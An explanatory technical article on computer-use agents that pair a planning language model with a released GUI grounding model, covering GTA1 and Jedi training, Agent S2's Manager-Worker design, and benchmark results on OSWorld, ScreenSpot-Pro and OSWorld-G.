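# Released GUI grounding models combined with external planners in computer-use agents

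## What are grounding models and planners, and why were they separated?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the same windows, menus and buttons that people use. The user states a goal in plain language, and the agent works towards it with mouse clicks and keystrokes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 such agents and found a shift towards building them on general-purpose AI models and towards giving them screenshots instead of text descriptions of the screen.

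Many of these agents contain two models, often from two different developers. The planner is a large language model that accepts images. It reads the task and the screen and decides the next action in words. The grounding model takes a screenshot and a short description of a target, such as "the Save button", and returns the point to click. (Researchers call this task GUI grounding, after "graphical user interface".)

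### One step of a task

OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, includes the request "Could you set the 'Dim screen when inactive' to off in settings?" *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent carrying it out. The settings menu has no entry with that exact wording, so the agent must work out which entry the user means.

Suppose the Settings window is already open. The wording and coordinates below are illustrative, but Agent S2 and similar agents use the same sequence.

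The scaffold, the ordinary program around the models, takes a screenshot and sends it to the planner with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The planner infers that dimming belongs with power saving. It outputs a click action and a description of the target, "the Power entry in the list on the left of the Settings window", but no coordinates. In Agent S2, the click action has a field for this description, along with fields for the number of clicks, the mouse button and any keys to hold down.

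The scaffold now sends the same screenshot and the description to the grounding model, which returns a pair of numbers, such as (212, 540), counted in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. The scaffold turns the pair into a command, click(212, 540), which moves the mouse there and clicks. The Power panel opens, the scaffold takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats, perhaps with the description "the switch beside Dim Screen". A key press needs no location, so when the planner proposes one, the scaffold runs it directly. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) describes its own agent handling key presses this way.

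The planner maps (I, o, h) to an action and a description d, where I is the user's instruction, o the current screenshot and h the history. The grounding model G then computes the coordinates G(o, d) = (x, y). Because G receives only the screenshot and the description, it can't tell from a phrase like "the Power entry" whether the user wants a brighter screen or something harmful.

### Composite and native agents

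An agent that combines a planner with a separate grounding model is called a composite agent, or sometimes a "two-stage" or "modular" agent. A native agent is a single model that reads the request, plans, and outputs actions with coordinates, such as click(212, 540). Savarese and colleagues give OpenAI's CUA and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use as examples of native agents, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) presents a more recent one, trained end to end on keyboard and mouse control.

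The case for the native design rests on a weakness of the composite one, in which the planner tells the grounding model what to click in a sentence. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) notes that this natural-language link can lose spatial and contextual information. For example, a planner may identify which of three identical close buttons it needs, but write only "the close button". A single model doesn't need this link, and its developers can train planning and clicking together, though this takes a very large amount of training data.

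Agashe and colleagues argue for separating planning from grounding because fine-tuning one model for a specialty often erodes its broader abilities, and because data that teach both reasoning and precise clicking are slow and expensive to collect. Separation also lets whoever runs a composite agent replace the planner without changing the grounding model.

### Why one model was not enough

General-purpose models could say which button to click well before they could click it accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of single clicks in professional software, OpenAI's GPT-4o hit between 0% and 1.5% of its targets, depending on the category of application. GTA1-7B, a grounding model with about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general models, hit 50.1% overall. Savarese and colleagues report both results.

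An experiment from January 2024 put a size on the problem for websites. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, built an agent named SeeAct around GPT-4V, then the strongest public model that accepted images. At each step GPT-4V received a screenshot, the task and the earlier actions, and wrote down what to do next. The researchers then converted that sentence into an action in four ways:

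- GPT-4V stated the target's text and type, and a program searched the page's code for a match.
- A small ranking model shortlisted 50 elements from the page's code, and GPT-4V picked one from a multiple-choice list.
- The program drew labelled boxes on the screenshot, and GPT-4V named a label.
- A person read GPT-4V's sentence and identified the element it meant.

The person stood in for perfect grounding, so any gap between the person's results and the others comes from converting the plan into actions, not from the plan itself. The researchers ran all four methods on recorded tasks from Mind2Web, which covers 137 real websites, using 30 tasks from each of three test sets. A step counted as a success only if both the element and the operation were right.

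| How SeeAct found the element | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Labelled boxes on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Multiple-choice list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V also attempted 90 tasks on live websites. It completed 46 (51.1%) when a person carried out its plans and 34 (37.8%) with the multiple-choice list. This gap is smaller than the step-by-step one, perhaps because a live site lets an agent recover from a wrong click. The live gap was wider on longer tasks, where an early mistake spoils the steps that follow.

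Zheng and colleagues also looked at 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong labelled box. In 54% of them, the target had no label and the model invented one. In the rest, the model found the element but attached the wrong label to it.

These numbers are dated, since GPT-4V is several generations old. SeeAct also had no separate grounding model. GPT-4V itself chose among elements taken from the page's code, which desktop programs often do not expose. The experiment therefore measures how much was lost between plan and click, but not how much of that loss a purpose-built grounding model would recover. Even with a person doing the clicking, almost half of the live tasks failed, so planning was a large problem too.

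Purpose-built grounding models followed within months. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes three stages. Early agents chained text recognition and image segmentation to a closed planner, and errors accumulated along the chain. Next came models trained to locate elements directly. The field then split into agents that pair such a model with a proprietary planner and agents that do everything in one model. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairing general models with grounding models trained on its Jedi dataset raised their OSWorld scores from 5% to 27%.

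The reason for keeping the two apart has since changed. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, Apple, October 2026) presents a new iPhone agent with a separate planner and grounding model. Duan and colleagues argue that finding a described element is a largely deterministic mapping that a model can learn from labelled examples, while planning is open-ended and benefits from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Reinforcement learning takes a lot of resources when every trial runs on a live device, and splitting the agent let them limit it to the planner.

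### How the benchmarks keep score

Some benchmarks test one click on a fixed screenshot and others test a whole task, and scores on one kind cannot be converted into scores on the other. Developers still report the two separately, as in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026).

To score single clicks, an annotator draws a box around the target, and a predicted point is correct if it falls inside the box. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of a program recorded its screenshots during their normal work. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, which is a square about 50 pixels wide on a 2560 by 1440 display.

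OSWorld-G, which Xie, Deng and colleagues published alongside the Jedi data, has 564 samples from screens that earlier agents had reached while attempting OSWorld tasks. Each sample has an original instruction and a rewritten one that requires no knowledge of the software. With the same weights and screenshots, GTA1-7B scored 55.1% on the original instructions and 67.7% on the rewritten ones. In a composite agent, the planner writes the instructions, so some of the agent's apparent grounding skill depends on the planner.

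In another 54 OSWorld-G samples, the instruction refers to something that is not on the screen, so the model should refuse. GTA1-7B scored 0% on these, while Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.9%.

The box rule somewhat undercounts correct clicks. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, executed the clicks of three strong models on a code-hosting site and an online shop. About one in five of the clicks that the box rule had rejected on the code site did what the instruction asked, as did about one in three in the shop, typically because a second link led to the same page. On ScreenSpot-v2, an older and easier test where the best models now score 93% to 96%, they put the undercount at 0.2 to 1.8 points. They did not test ScreenSpot-Pro or OSWorld-G, but both use the same rule, so a lead of a point or two on either probably means little.

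The main benchmark for whole tasks is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks on Ubuntu in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. A script for each task checks the final state of the machine, such as whether a file has the right contents or a setting has changed, regardless of the steps taken to get there. Most scores are 1 or 0, with partial credit on some tasks. In the first round of tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

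An agent also has a step budget, the number of actions it may take before the task counts as failed. The original experiments allowed 15, and later ones often allow 100. The budget greatly affects scores. OpenAI's o3 model, without a grounding model, scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on its budget, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, published a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 after working through about 300 reports of problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions, and scripts that rejected valid solutions. No fixed adjustment converts scores on the original to scores on the corrected version. In the results that Savarese and colleagues compiled, GTA1-7B with o3 as planner scored 45.2% on the original and 53.1% on the corrected version, both with 100 steps, while the native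 agent UI-TARS-1.5 scored 42.5% and 41.8%.

Neither version of OSWorld measures clicking alone. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed each task and judged that about 15% need only a text terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. An agent that writes code well can therefore raise its score while hardly using its grounding model. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

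*Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to Windows. It adapts about two thirds of its 154 tasks from OSWorld and likewise checks the final state of the machine. People completed 74.5% of the tasks. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 for longer workflows, but most published comparisons of planners and grounding models use the older benchmarks.

### What a release does

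A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and a fairly short program that runs them. GTA1 and the Jedi models have released weights, which anyone can download. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. It can remove the download page, but copies people have already downloaded keep working without contacting the developer or needing its permission to run. Anyone with a copy can share it, or train it further and publish the result under another name. A licence may forbid some uses, and a court may enforce it against someone the developer can identify, but the licence does not stop the model from running. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch.

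Unlike a developer that releases its model's weights, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. A typical composite agent combines a planner that its developer can still change or shut off with a released grounding model that its developer can no longer control in this way. If the planner's weights are also public, neither developer has that control.

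Because a release is permanent, a grounding model also stays available for planners that did not exist when its developer decided to release it. Savarese and colleagues used o3 as their default planner and also report results with GPT-5. Anyone who had already downloaded GTA1 could make the same switch without new weights.

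## How does a grounding model turn a description into a click?

A grounding model is a language model that accepts images and chooses where to click by writing two numbers, the coordinates of the click. Savarese and colleagues give GTA1-7B a short fixed prompt with each request. The prompt instructs the model to locate interface elements, gives the height and width of the image, and requires an answer in the form (x,y). The rest of the input is the screenshot and the planner's description.

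Because the model processes a screenshot as a grid of tiles, a program first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot becomes 1932 by 1092. If the model outputs (212, 540), the program scales the point back to about (211, 534) on the real screen.

The model generates its answer one piece of text at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities. With some randomness switched on, it can give a different point each time it receives the same request, and GTA1's training depends on this variation.

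### Cleaning the training data

Each GTA1 training example has a screenshot, a description and a box around the right target. Savarese and colleagues sampled 70,000 examples from five existing collections of web, desktop and mobile screens. In such collections, software usually produces the boxes by reading element positions from a page's code or from the accessibility data that screen readers use. The positions can be wrong if the page was still loading or an animation was running when the screenshot was taken, and training on a wrong box would reward clicks on empty space.

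To catch these errors, the researchers ran OmniParser, a program that finds interface elements from pixels alone, and compared each recorded box with the boxes OmniParser found. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and discarded any example whose recorded box had an IoU below 0.3 with every detected box.

Suppose the recorded box is 100 pixels wide and 40 tall, and OmniParser finds a box of the same size 60 pixels further right. The boxes share 1,600 square pixels and together cover 6,400, so the IoU is 0.25 and the filter discards the example. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and the filter keeps the example, even though half of the recorded box lies off the button. The filter therefore removes only large errors. It presumably also discards some good examples whose target OmniParser failed to detect.

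### Learning from hits and misses

GTA1 learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request with one another. For each example the model answers eight times. An answer earns a reward r of 1 if its point lies inside the box and 0 if it does not. The training program then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

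Here m is the mean of the eight rewards and s is their standard deviation.

If two of the eight clicks hit, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so training makes the two hits more probable and the six misses less probable. If seven of the eight had hit, each hit would have an advantage of about +0.38 and the miss about −2.65, because the rarer outcome has a larger effect per answer.

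When all eight answers hit, or all eight miss, no answer is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the example. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO and chose their examples to avoid this. They had the model try four wordings of each description and kept the example only if the model hit the target one to three times.

The last step limits how far one round of training can change the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training maximises the average, over the eight answers, of

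min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Take a hit with an advantage of 1.73. If an update makes that answer 1.5 times as probable, the two terms are 2.60 and 2.08, and the smaller one counts. The result is the same as for a ratio of 1.2, so training gains nothing by raising the probability of a hit more than 20%. For a miss, the gain stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit does not protect an update that goes the wrong way. If a miss becomes 1.5 times as probable, the terms are −0.87 and −0.69, and the full penalty of −0.87 applies.

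GTA1-7B needed about 250 such updates, which took 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about two days.

### Why any point inside the target counts

Most earlier grounding models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer, in this case the centre of the target. But a click anywhere on the target works. On a search bar 400 pixels wide and 30 tall, centred on (600, 100), a click at (450, 100) is 150 pixels from the centre and works, while a click at (600, 120) is only 20 pixels from the centre and misses. Training towards the centre penalises the first click even though it works. Savarese and colleagues argue that this mismatch hurts models most on complex, high-resolution screens.

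They also tested two rewards besides the one for hitting the target. An IoU reward encouraged the model to predict the target's whole box, and a format reward encouraged it to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Rewards used | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Click and format | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
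| Click, IoU and format | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |
| Click and IoU | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |

The click reward alone did best on two of the three benchmarks. It trailed by 0.8 points on ScreenSpot-v2, but that gap is too small to matter, since Yuan and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed can move the score by up to 2.6 points.

None of these four runs rewarded closeness to the centre, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about centres. Shi and colleagues tested it more directly by training one 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with different rewards. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 67.6% before reinforcement learning. It then scored 70.5% with a reward for any point inside the box, 69.6% with a reward that shrank with distance from the centre, and 70.8% with a bell-shaped reward around the centre. Reinforcement learning therefore added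 two to three points, while the shape of the reward changed the score by about one point. The reward for any hit is simple and fits the task, but it probably explains only a small part of GTA1's results. GTA1's prompt still includes an instruction to return the centre of the element.

Yuan and colleagues also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for clicks that landed outside the box but had the same effect as a click inside it. Across three random seeds and four test sets, this produced no stable gain.

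Written reasoning made little difference on single-click tests in most of Savarese and colleagues' comparisons. It raised success from 39% to 44% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, where the model also received the overall task and the earlier steps. A model that receives only a screenshot and a description such as "the Save button" has much less to reason about.

### Where most of the skill comes from

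GTA1-7B got most of its skill at locating elements from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the released model whose weights it started from. In the scores that Shi and colleagues compiled, UI-TARS-1.5-7B hits 49.6% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and GTA1-7B hits 50.1%. The gains are larger on other tests, such as a rise from 64.2% to 67.7% on OSWorld-G with rewritten instructions.

Jedi shows how a developer can build up that skill from a general model. Xie and colleagues synthesised 4 million examples of three kinds:

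- Icons came from code repositories, websites and the program files of desktop software.
- Components, such as sliders and menus, came mostly from interface code that language models wrote and a browser framework rendered.
- Layouts came from professional design templates and from screenshots of real applications.

Rendered code and design files record the exact position of every element, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. Language models then wrote descriptions of what each element looks like and does. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with released weights, on these data and cleaned examples from earlier collections. They trained it both to find an element from its description and to describe the element inside a given box.

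The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G with the original instructions. Some of the layout screenshots, like OSWorld-G's test screens, came from agents attempting OSWorld tasks, so the OSWorld-G gain may overstate how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar software. Xie and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, and its accuracy was still rising at 100%.

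Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Jedi model took about 30 hours on 64 H100 chips, about two and a half times the chip-hours of GTA1-7B's final training. The GTA1-7B figure excludes the compute ByteDance had already used to train UI-TARS.

### Clearer descriptions, better clicks

The rewritten instructions in OSWorld-G supply knowledge of the software that the model would otherwise need. For example, one original instruction is "Open the filter function for search settings," and the rewritten version describes a button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. A model can follow the rewritten version without knowing that a funnel stands for filtering.

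| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 52.8% | 64.2% | 11.4 |
| Jedi-7B | 54.1% | 63.8% | 9.7 |
| GTA1-7B | 55.1% | 67.7% | 12.6 |
| GTA1-32B | 65.2% | 72.2% | 7.0 |

*MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figures from a rerun of GTA1-7B, 55.1% on the original instructions and 67.6% on the rewritten ones. The gain from better wording is several times that from GTA1's reinforcement learning, which added 2.3 points to UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the original instructions and 3.5 on the rewritten ones. People who knew the software and could see the screen rewrote the instructions, so a planner will match this gain only if it knows the software about as well.

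Vaguer wording has the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite literal instructions as tasks phrased the way a user might, so that an instruction to click the link "1.25.0" became a request to go to the admin configuration page. Accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop, of 27 to 56 points, in three 7-billion-parameter models when an instruction identified the target by its position relative to other elements instead of naming it. This is a problem for a planner that has to tell apart three identical close buttons, because position may be the only difference between them.

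Instructions with the same meaning can produce different clicks. Shi and colleagues took the 564 rewritten OSWorld-G instructions and added three paraphrases of each, which they checked by hand for equivalence. Their best model hit 75.3% of the targets under at least one of the four wordings but only 60.5% under all four, so the result depended on phrasing for about one target in seven. They had trained this model to cope with varied wording by having it describe a target and then locate the target from its own description. The model they started from had a wider gap, 73.4% against 56.0%.

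A developer can also train the planner to write descriptions that a grounding model can use. In *Co-EPG*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues reward a planner when grounding models turn its description into a click inside the right box. They combine the results of several models, giving more weight to the more confident ones, to avoid fitting the planner to one model's quirks. The improved planner then helps produce new training data for the grounding model, so the two improve in turn.

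### Targets that are not on the screen

The planner's description sometimes refers to something that isn't on the screen, such as the Firefox icon when the screen shows only the mail program Thunderbird. The grounding model should then report that the target is missing, because clicking the nearest lookalike could do damage that the agent can't undo.

Most released models almost never decline when the target is missing. GTA1, UI-TARS and Qwen2.5-VL declined none of the 54 such items in OSWorld-G, and Jedi and OS-Atlas each declined four (7.4%). GTA1's result follows from its training, in which every example had a target and only a click inside the target's box earned a reward. Jedi's result is more surprising, because Xie and colleagues had added 2.6 million training examples that paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot.

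Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, did much better with a similar idea. They paired instructions and interface elements at random, then used several models to confirm that each pair was impossible. Their GUI-Owl-1.5 models, which have released weights, declined between 5.6% of the 54 items, for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons first, and 70.4%, for the version of the same size that answers directly. Each item moves the score by almost two points, but the spread is far too large for chance.

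Some of the variation between models may come from scoring. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a later benchmark, counts a refusal only in a prescribed form, such as the coordinates [-1, -1] or a set phrase, so it would mark a model wrong for reporting a missing button in its own words. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) adds a separate check on whether the screen contains a suitable target. Making such a check stricter catches more impossible requests but also blocks more possible ones, and *MEGA-GUI* counts both the correct refusals on the 54 infeasible OSWorld-G items and the wrong refusals on the 510 feasible ones.

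None of this measures whether a model declines harmful requests. If a planner passes the description "the Send button" to send a fraudulent email, a model with a perfect score on the 54 items would still return the button's position, because the button is on the screen.

### The strongest released models in 2026

GUI-Owl-1.5 is a family of native agents, but Xu and colleagues also trained the models to work as components of larger systems, so a developer can use one as the grounding model in a composite agent. The scores below are for the versions that answer directly. The zoom column gives results when a program first finds the rough area, then enlarges it and has the model locate the target again. The GTA1-7B figure comes from Chen and colleagues' more elaborate zoom method, which tries several areas and has the model check each candidate click.

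| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro with zoom | OSWorld-G, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B (2025) | 50.1% | 59.1% | 67.7% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 66.6% | not reported | 69.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 66.8% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 72.9% | 80.3% | 69.7% |

*POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model built only for grounding, which scored 59.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. General models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o, which hit almost none of the targets. Xu and colleagues list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%, almost the same as GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. They list ByteDance's Seed1.8 at 73.1% with cropping, about seven points below GUI-Owl-1.5-32B with zoom.

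Zooming needs no new training, so anyone can add it to a model after its release. It helps mainly with tiny targets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose by more than 14 points on targets smaller than one of the model's image tiles, but fell by 2.3 points on targets at least four tiles across. Zooming is also slow and takes a lot of computation. For one model, their method processed about 36,000 tokens of image input per ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, against 6,300 for a single zoom.

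On OSWorld-G the newer models have a much smaller lead, and part of it comes from refusals. If the overall score counts all 564 items equally, GTA1-7B's 67.7% is about 382 hits, all among the 510 items with a real target, or 75% of them. The 32-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 gets about 393 items right, but about 37 of those are refusals, so it hits about 70% of the real targets. With the original instructions the order reverses, with about 66% for GUI-Owl-1.5 and 61% for GTA1-7B. GUI-Owl-1.5 does better when descriptions assume knowledge of the software, but GTA1-7B does at least as well when they are clear. On ordinary desktop screens, a planner that writes clear descriptions may therefore get as many correct clicks from a small 2025 model as from a much larger 2026 one.

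## How does Agent S2 divide the work between models?

Simular, a company that builds computer-use agents, released Agent S2 and its code in spring 2025. Agent S2 splits planning between two roles, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager breaks the user's request into subgoals. The Worker takes one subgoal at a time, chooses each action and describes where on the screen it should happen. One of three "experts" then determines how to carry out the action. One expert, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, is a grounding model, and the other two are conventional software for selecting text and filling in spreadsheets.

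In each test that Agashe and colleagues report, a single language model fills both planning roles through separate calls, so "Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet" means that Anthropic's model did all of the planning. Simular's *Agent S2 Technical Review* (2025) justifies the split between planning and grounding by arguing that each model gets the half of the problem closer to its training, since developers train general models to reason and grounding models to locate things on screens.

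### The earlier Agent S

Simular's first agent, Agent S (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024), had a Manager and a Worker but no grounding model. It took the positions of buttons and fields from the desktop's accessibility data and numbered every element. The planner clicked by naming a number, much as GPT-4V did in SeeAct's multiple-choice method. A text-recognition program also read the screenshot and added any text the accessibility data lacked. With GPT-4o as planner, Agent S completed 20.58% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 11.21% for OSWorld's own baseline agent.

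Agent S2 dropped the numbered list of screen elements and works from screenshots alone. It can therefore act on any point, including ones the list would leave out, such as a spot on a drawing canvas or the gap between two words, but it needs a model that can find that point.

Agent S2 kept the memory from Agent S. At the start of a task, the Manager turns the request into a "how to" question, searches the web, and looks up summaries of similar past tasks. The Worker looks up more detailed records of similar subtasks. To fill the memory before testing, Agent S had practised on tasks that a language model invented. Some of these started from the same screens as OSWorld's test tasks, but the tasks were different.

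### From a subgoal to a click

Agent S2 divides the planner's job, which is to turn the user's instruction I, the screenshot o and the history h into an action and a description d, between the Manager and the Worker. The visual expert then supplies the coordinates:

- The Manager maps I, o and any earlier subgoals to a list of subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
- The Worker maps the current subgoal, o and h to one action, with a description d if the action needs a position.
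- The visual expert maps o and d to a point (x, y).

The Worker chooses from 13 actions, and its choice determines which expert, if any, is used. Four actions (clicking, typing into a field, scrolling and dragging) need a position, so the Worker writes a description of the target, or two descriptions for a drag. One action highlights a passage of text, and another sets the contents of spreadsheet cells. The remaining seven, such as pressing a key combination, waiting or reporting that a subgoal is complete, need no expert.

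| Expert | What the Worker supplies | What does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | A description of one point | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | One pair of coordinates |
| Textual | The exact words that begin and end a passage | Tesseract, a text-recognition program | Coordinates of both ends |
| Structural | Cell names and their new values | The program interface of the LibreOffice office suite | Changed cells, with no coordinates |

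UI-TARS-72B-DPO, whose weights ByteDance has released, is a native agent that can plan, but Agent S2 uses it only to locate things on the screen. At two bytes per weight, its 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes, so it needs far more hardware than GTA1-7B. According to the setup instructions for Simular's *Agent S* code, users can also choose a version with 7 billion parameters, but the larger one performs better. Users can run either version on their own machines or on a hosting service.

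Grounding models use different coordinate scales. According to the documentation for *gui agents*, Simular's software package, UI-TARS-72B gives coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the screen size, while the newer UI-TARS-1.5-7B uses a 1920 by 1080 scale. Anyone who swaps one for the other must change two settings, or clicks will land in the wrong place. For example, if UI-TARS-72B returns (212, 540), the scaffold has to convert this to about (407, 583) on a 1920 by 1080 display. Without the conversion, the click would land 195 pixels too far left.

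Agent S2 uses a textual expert because selecting text requires more precision than clicking a button. A selection that starts a few pixels off adds or drops a letter. Training that rewards any point inside a box, like GTA1's, does not teach a model to hit an edge. Tesseract finds the position of each word in the image, so the Worker only has to quote the first and last words of the passage.

The structural expert edits spreadsheets through a program instead of the mouse. In one OSWorld task, the agent must add a "Profit" column that subtracts the cost of goods from sales for each week. The Worker passes the expert a set of cells and values, and the program writes them all into the sheet in one step. If the sheet covered ten weeks, typing the heading and formulas cell by cell would take 11 actions, most of a 15-step budget. Agashe and colleagues describe Agent S2 as needing only screenshots.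 That is true of its input, but its spreadsheet edits go through a program interface that a pure point-and-click agent lacks.

### One selection, two experts

In one run that Agashe and colleagues illustrate, the agent had to select a paragraph in a document. The Worker first used the visual expert, but the selection went wrong. It then switched to the textual expert, which found the passage from its words, and reported success once the paragraph was selected. The Manager wrote a new plan based on the current screen, and the Worker began the next subgoal.

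The correction came entirely from the planning side. Nothing in the input to UI-TARS could show that an earlier click had missed, but the Worker had the next screenshot and the record of its own actions. Agent S2 also makes a separate "reflection" call after each action, in which the planning model uses the new screenshot to assess whether the action had its intended effect.

A grounding model without a memory can trap an agent in a loop. If the Worker sends the same description with an unchanged screenshot, the model will probably return much the same point. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) examined failures of the GTA1 agent, which also pairs a planner with a separate grounding model. It attributed 23% of the agent's errors to poor visual grounding, which added as many as 30 steps to a single task. In tasks that failed after 50 or more steps, 66% of the steps went to looping.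 In the paper's example, an agent plans to open a blue folder, clicks the wrong place, recognises this on reflection, and then repeats the same plan and click. Agent S2's Worker can get out of such a loop by rewording the description or using a different expert.

### Replanning after every subgoal

The first Agent S planned reactively. The Manager wrote a list of subgoals at the start, and the Worker carried them out in order. The Manager wrote a new list only if the Worker reported that a subgoal had failed, no matter how much the screen had changed.

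In Agent S2's proactive planning, the Manager revises the plan after every subgoal, whether or not it succeeded. Suppose the first plan is g′₁, g′₂, g′₃. When the Worker finishes g′₁, the Manager receives the original instruction, the earlier subgoals and the latest screenshot, and writes a new list g″₂, g″₃. The Worker then starts on g″₂. The Manager can keep, reword or replace the old subgoals.

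Suppose the request is to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" and that, before the Settings window is open, the Manager plans to open Settings, open the entry with that name, and switch it off. No such entry exists. In a reactive agent, the Worker would look for it, perhaps for several steps, and the Manager would not reconsider until the Worker gave up. A proactive Manager receives a screenshot of the Settings window as soon as the first subgoal is done, and can change the second subgoal to opening the Power panel.

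Replanning also helps when something unexpected appears, such as a pop-up that the earlier plan has no step for closing. In the launch announcement, Agashe and colleagues argue that waiting for an error to replan is wasteful because the agent then needs extra steps to backtrack and can make further errors on the way. Sometimes the revision only adds detail. When the agent had to create a desktop shortcut to a Windows folder called "Projects", the Manager made the current subgoal more specific as the run went on.

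Agent S2 makes an extra call to the planning model for every subgoal, which adds little to the calls it already makes at every step.

### Where the time goes

On a task with three subgoals of four clicks each, Agent S2 makes 12 Worker calls, 12 reflection calls, 12 grounding calls and four Manager calls, one for the first plan and three for revisions. The grounding model handles 12 of the 40 calls but takes up a much smaller share of the time.

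Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 on 39 OSWorld tasks. They used GPT-4.1 for planning and reflection, and ran UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the smaller grounding model, on one Nvidia A6000 graphics card. Planning took 53% of the time and reflection 34%. Grounding took 4%, slightly more than the one search for past experience at the start of each task.

The two models differ in speed mainly because of their inputs. The planning model receives all previous steps, including their screenshots, so its input grows as the task goes on, and a late step can take about three times as long as an early one. Half of the large-model calls had more than roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens of new input, which meant 20 to 30 seconds per step. The grounding model receives one screenshot and a description, and always returns 12 tokens. In one task, the agent successfully created a remote-login account with access to a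 single folder, but it used all 50 steps and took more than 40 minutes.

Much of that time is spent on steps a person would not need. Abhyankar and colleagues recorded the shortest sequence of steps they could find for each OSWorld task and compared it with the steps 16 agents took. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The researchers also devised a score that gives less credit when a successful agent takes extra steps, so an agent that takes 20 steps on a 10-step task earns half credit. The score falls further when an agent uses many steps on tasks it fails. An Agent S2 entry that completed 41.4% of OSWorld tasks scored 15.6% on this measure.

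Agent S2 is inefficient partly because it repeats its whole cycle for each action. To print a document in black and white, a person ticks a box and presses "Print", and both may be visible on the same screen. Agent S2 plans, clicks and reflects to tick the box, then does all three again to press "Print". A faster grounding model would hardly help, because grounding is a small part of each cycle.

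### Results against single models

Agashe and colleagues ran Agent S2 on all 369 tasks of the original OSWorld. The table compares Agent S2 with native agents, including the two models it was built from.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenAI's CUA | 19.7% | 32.6% |
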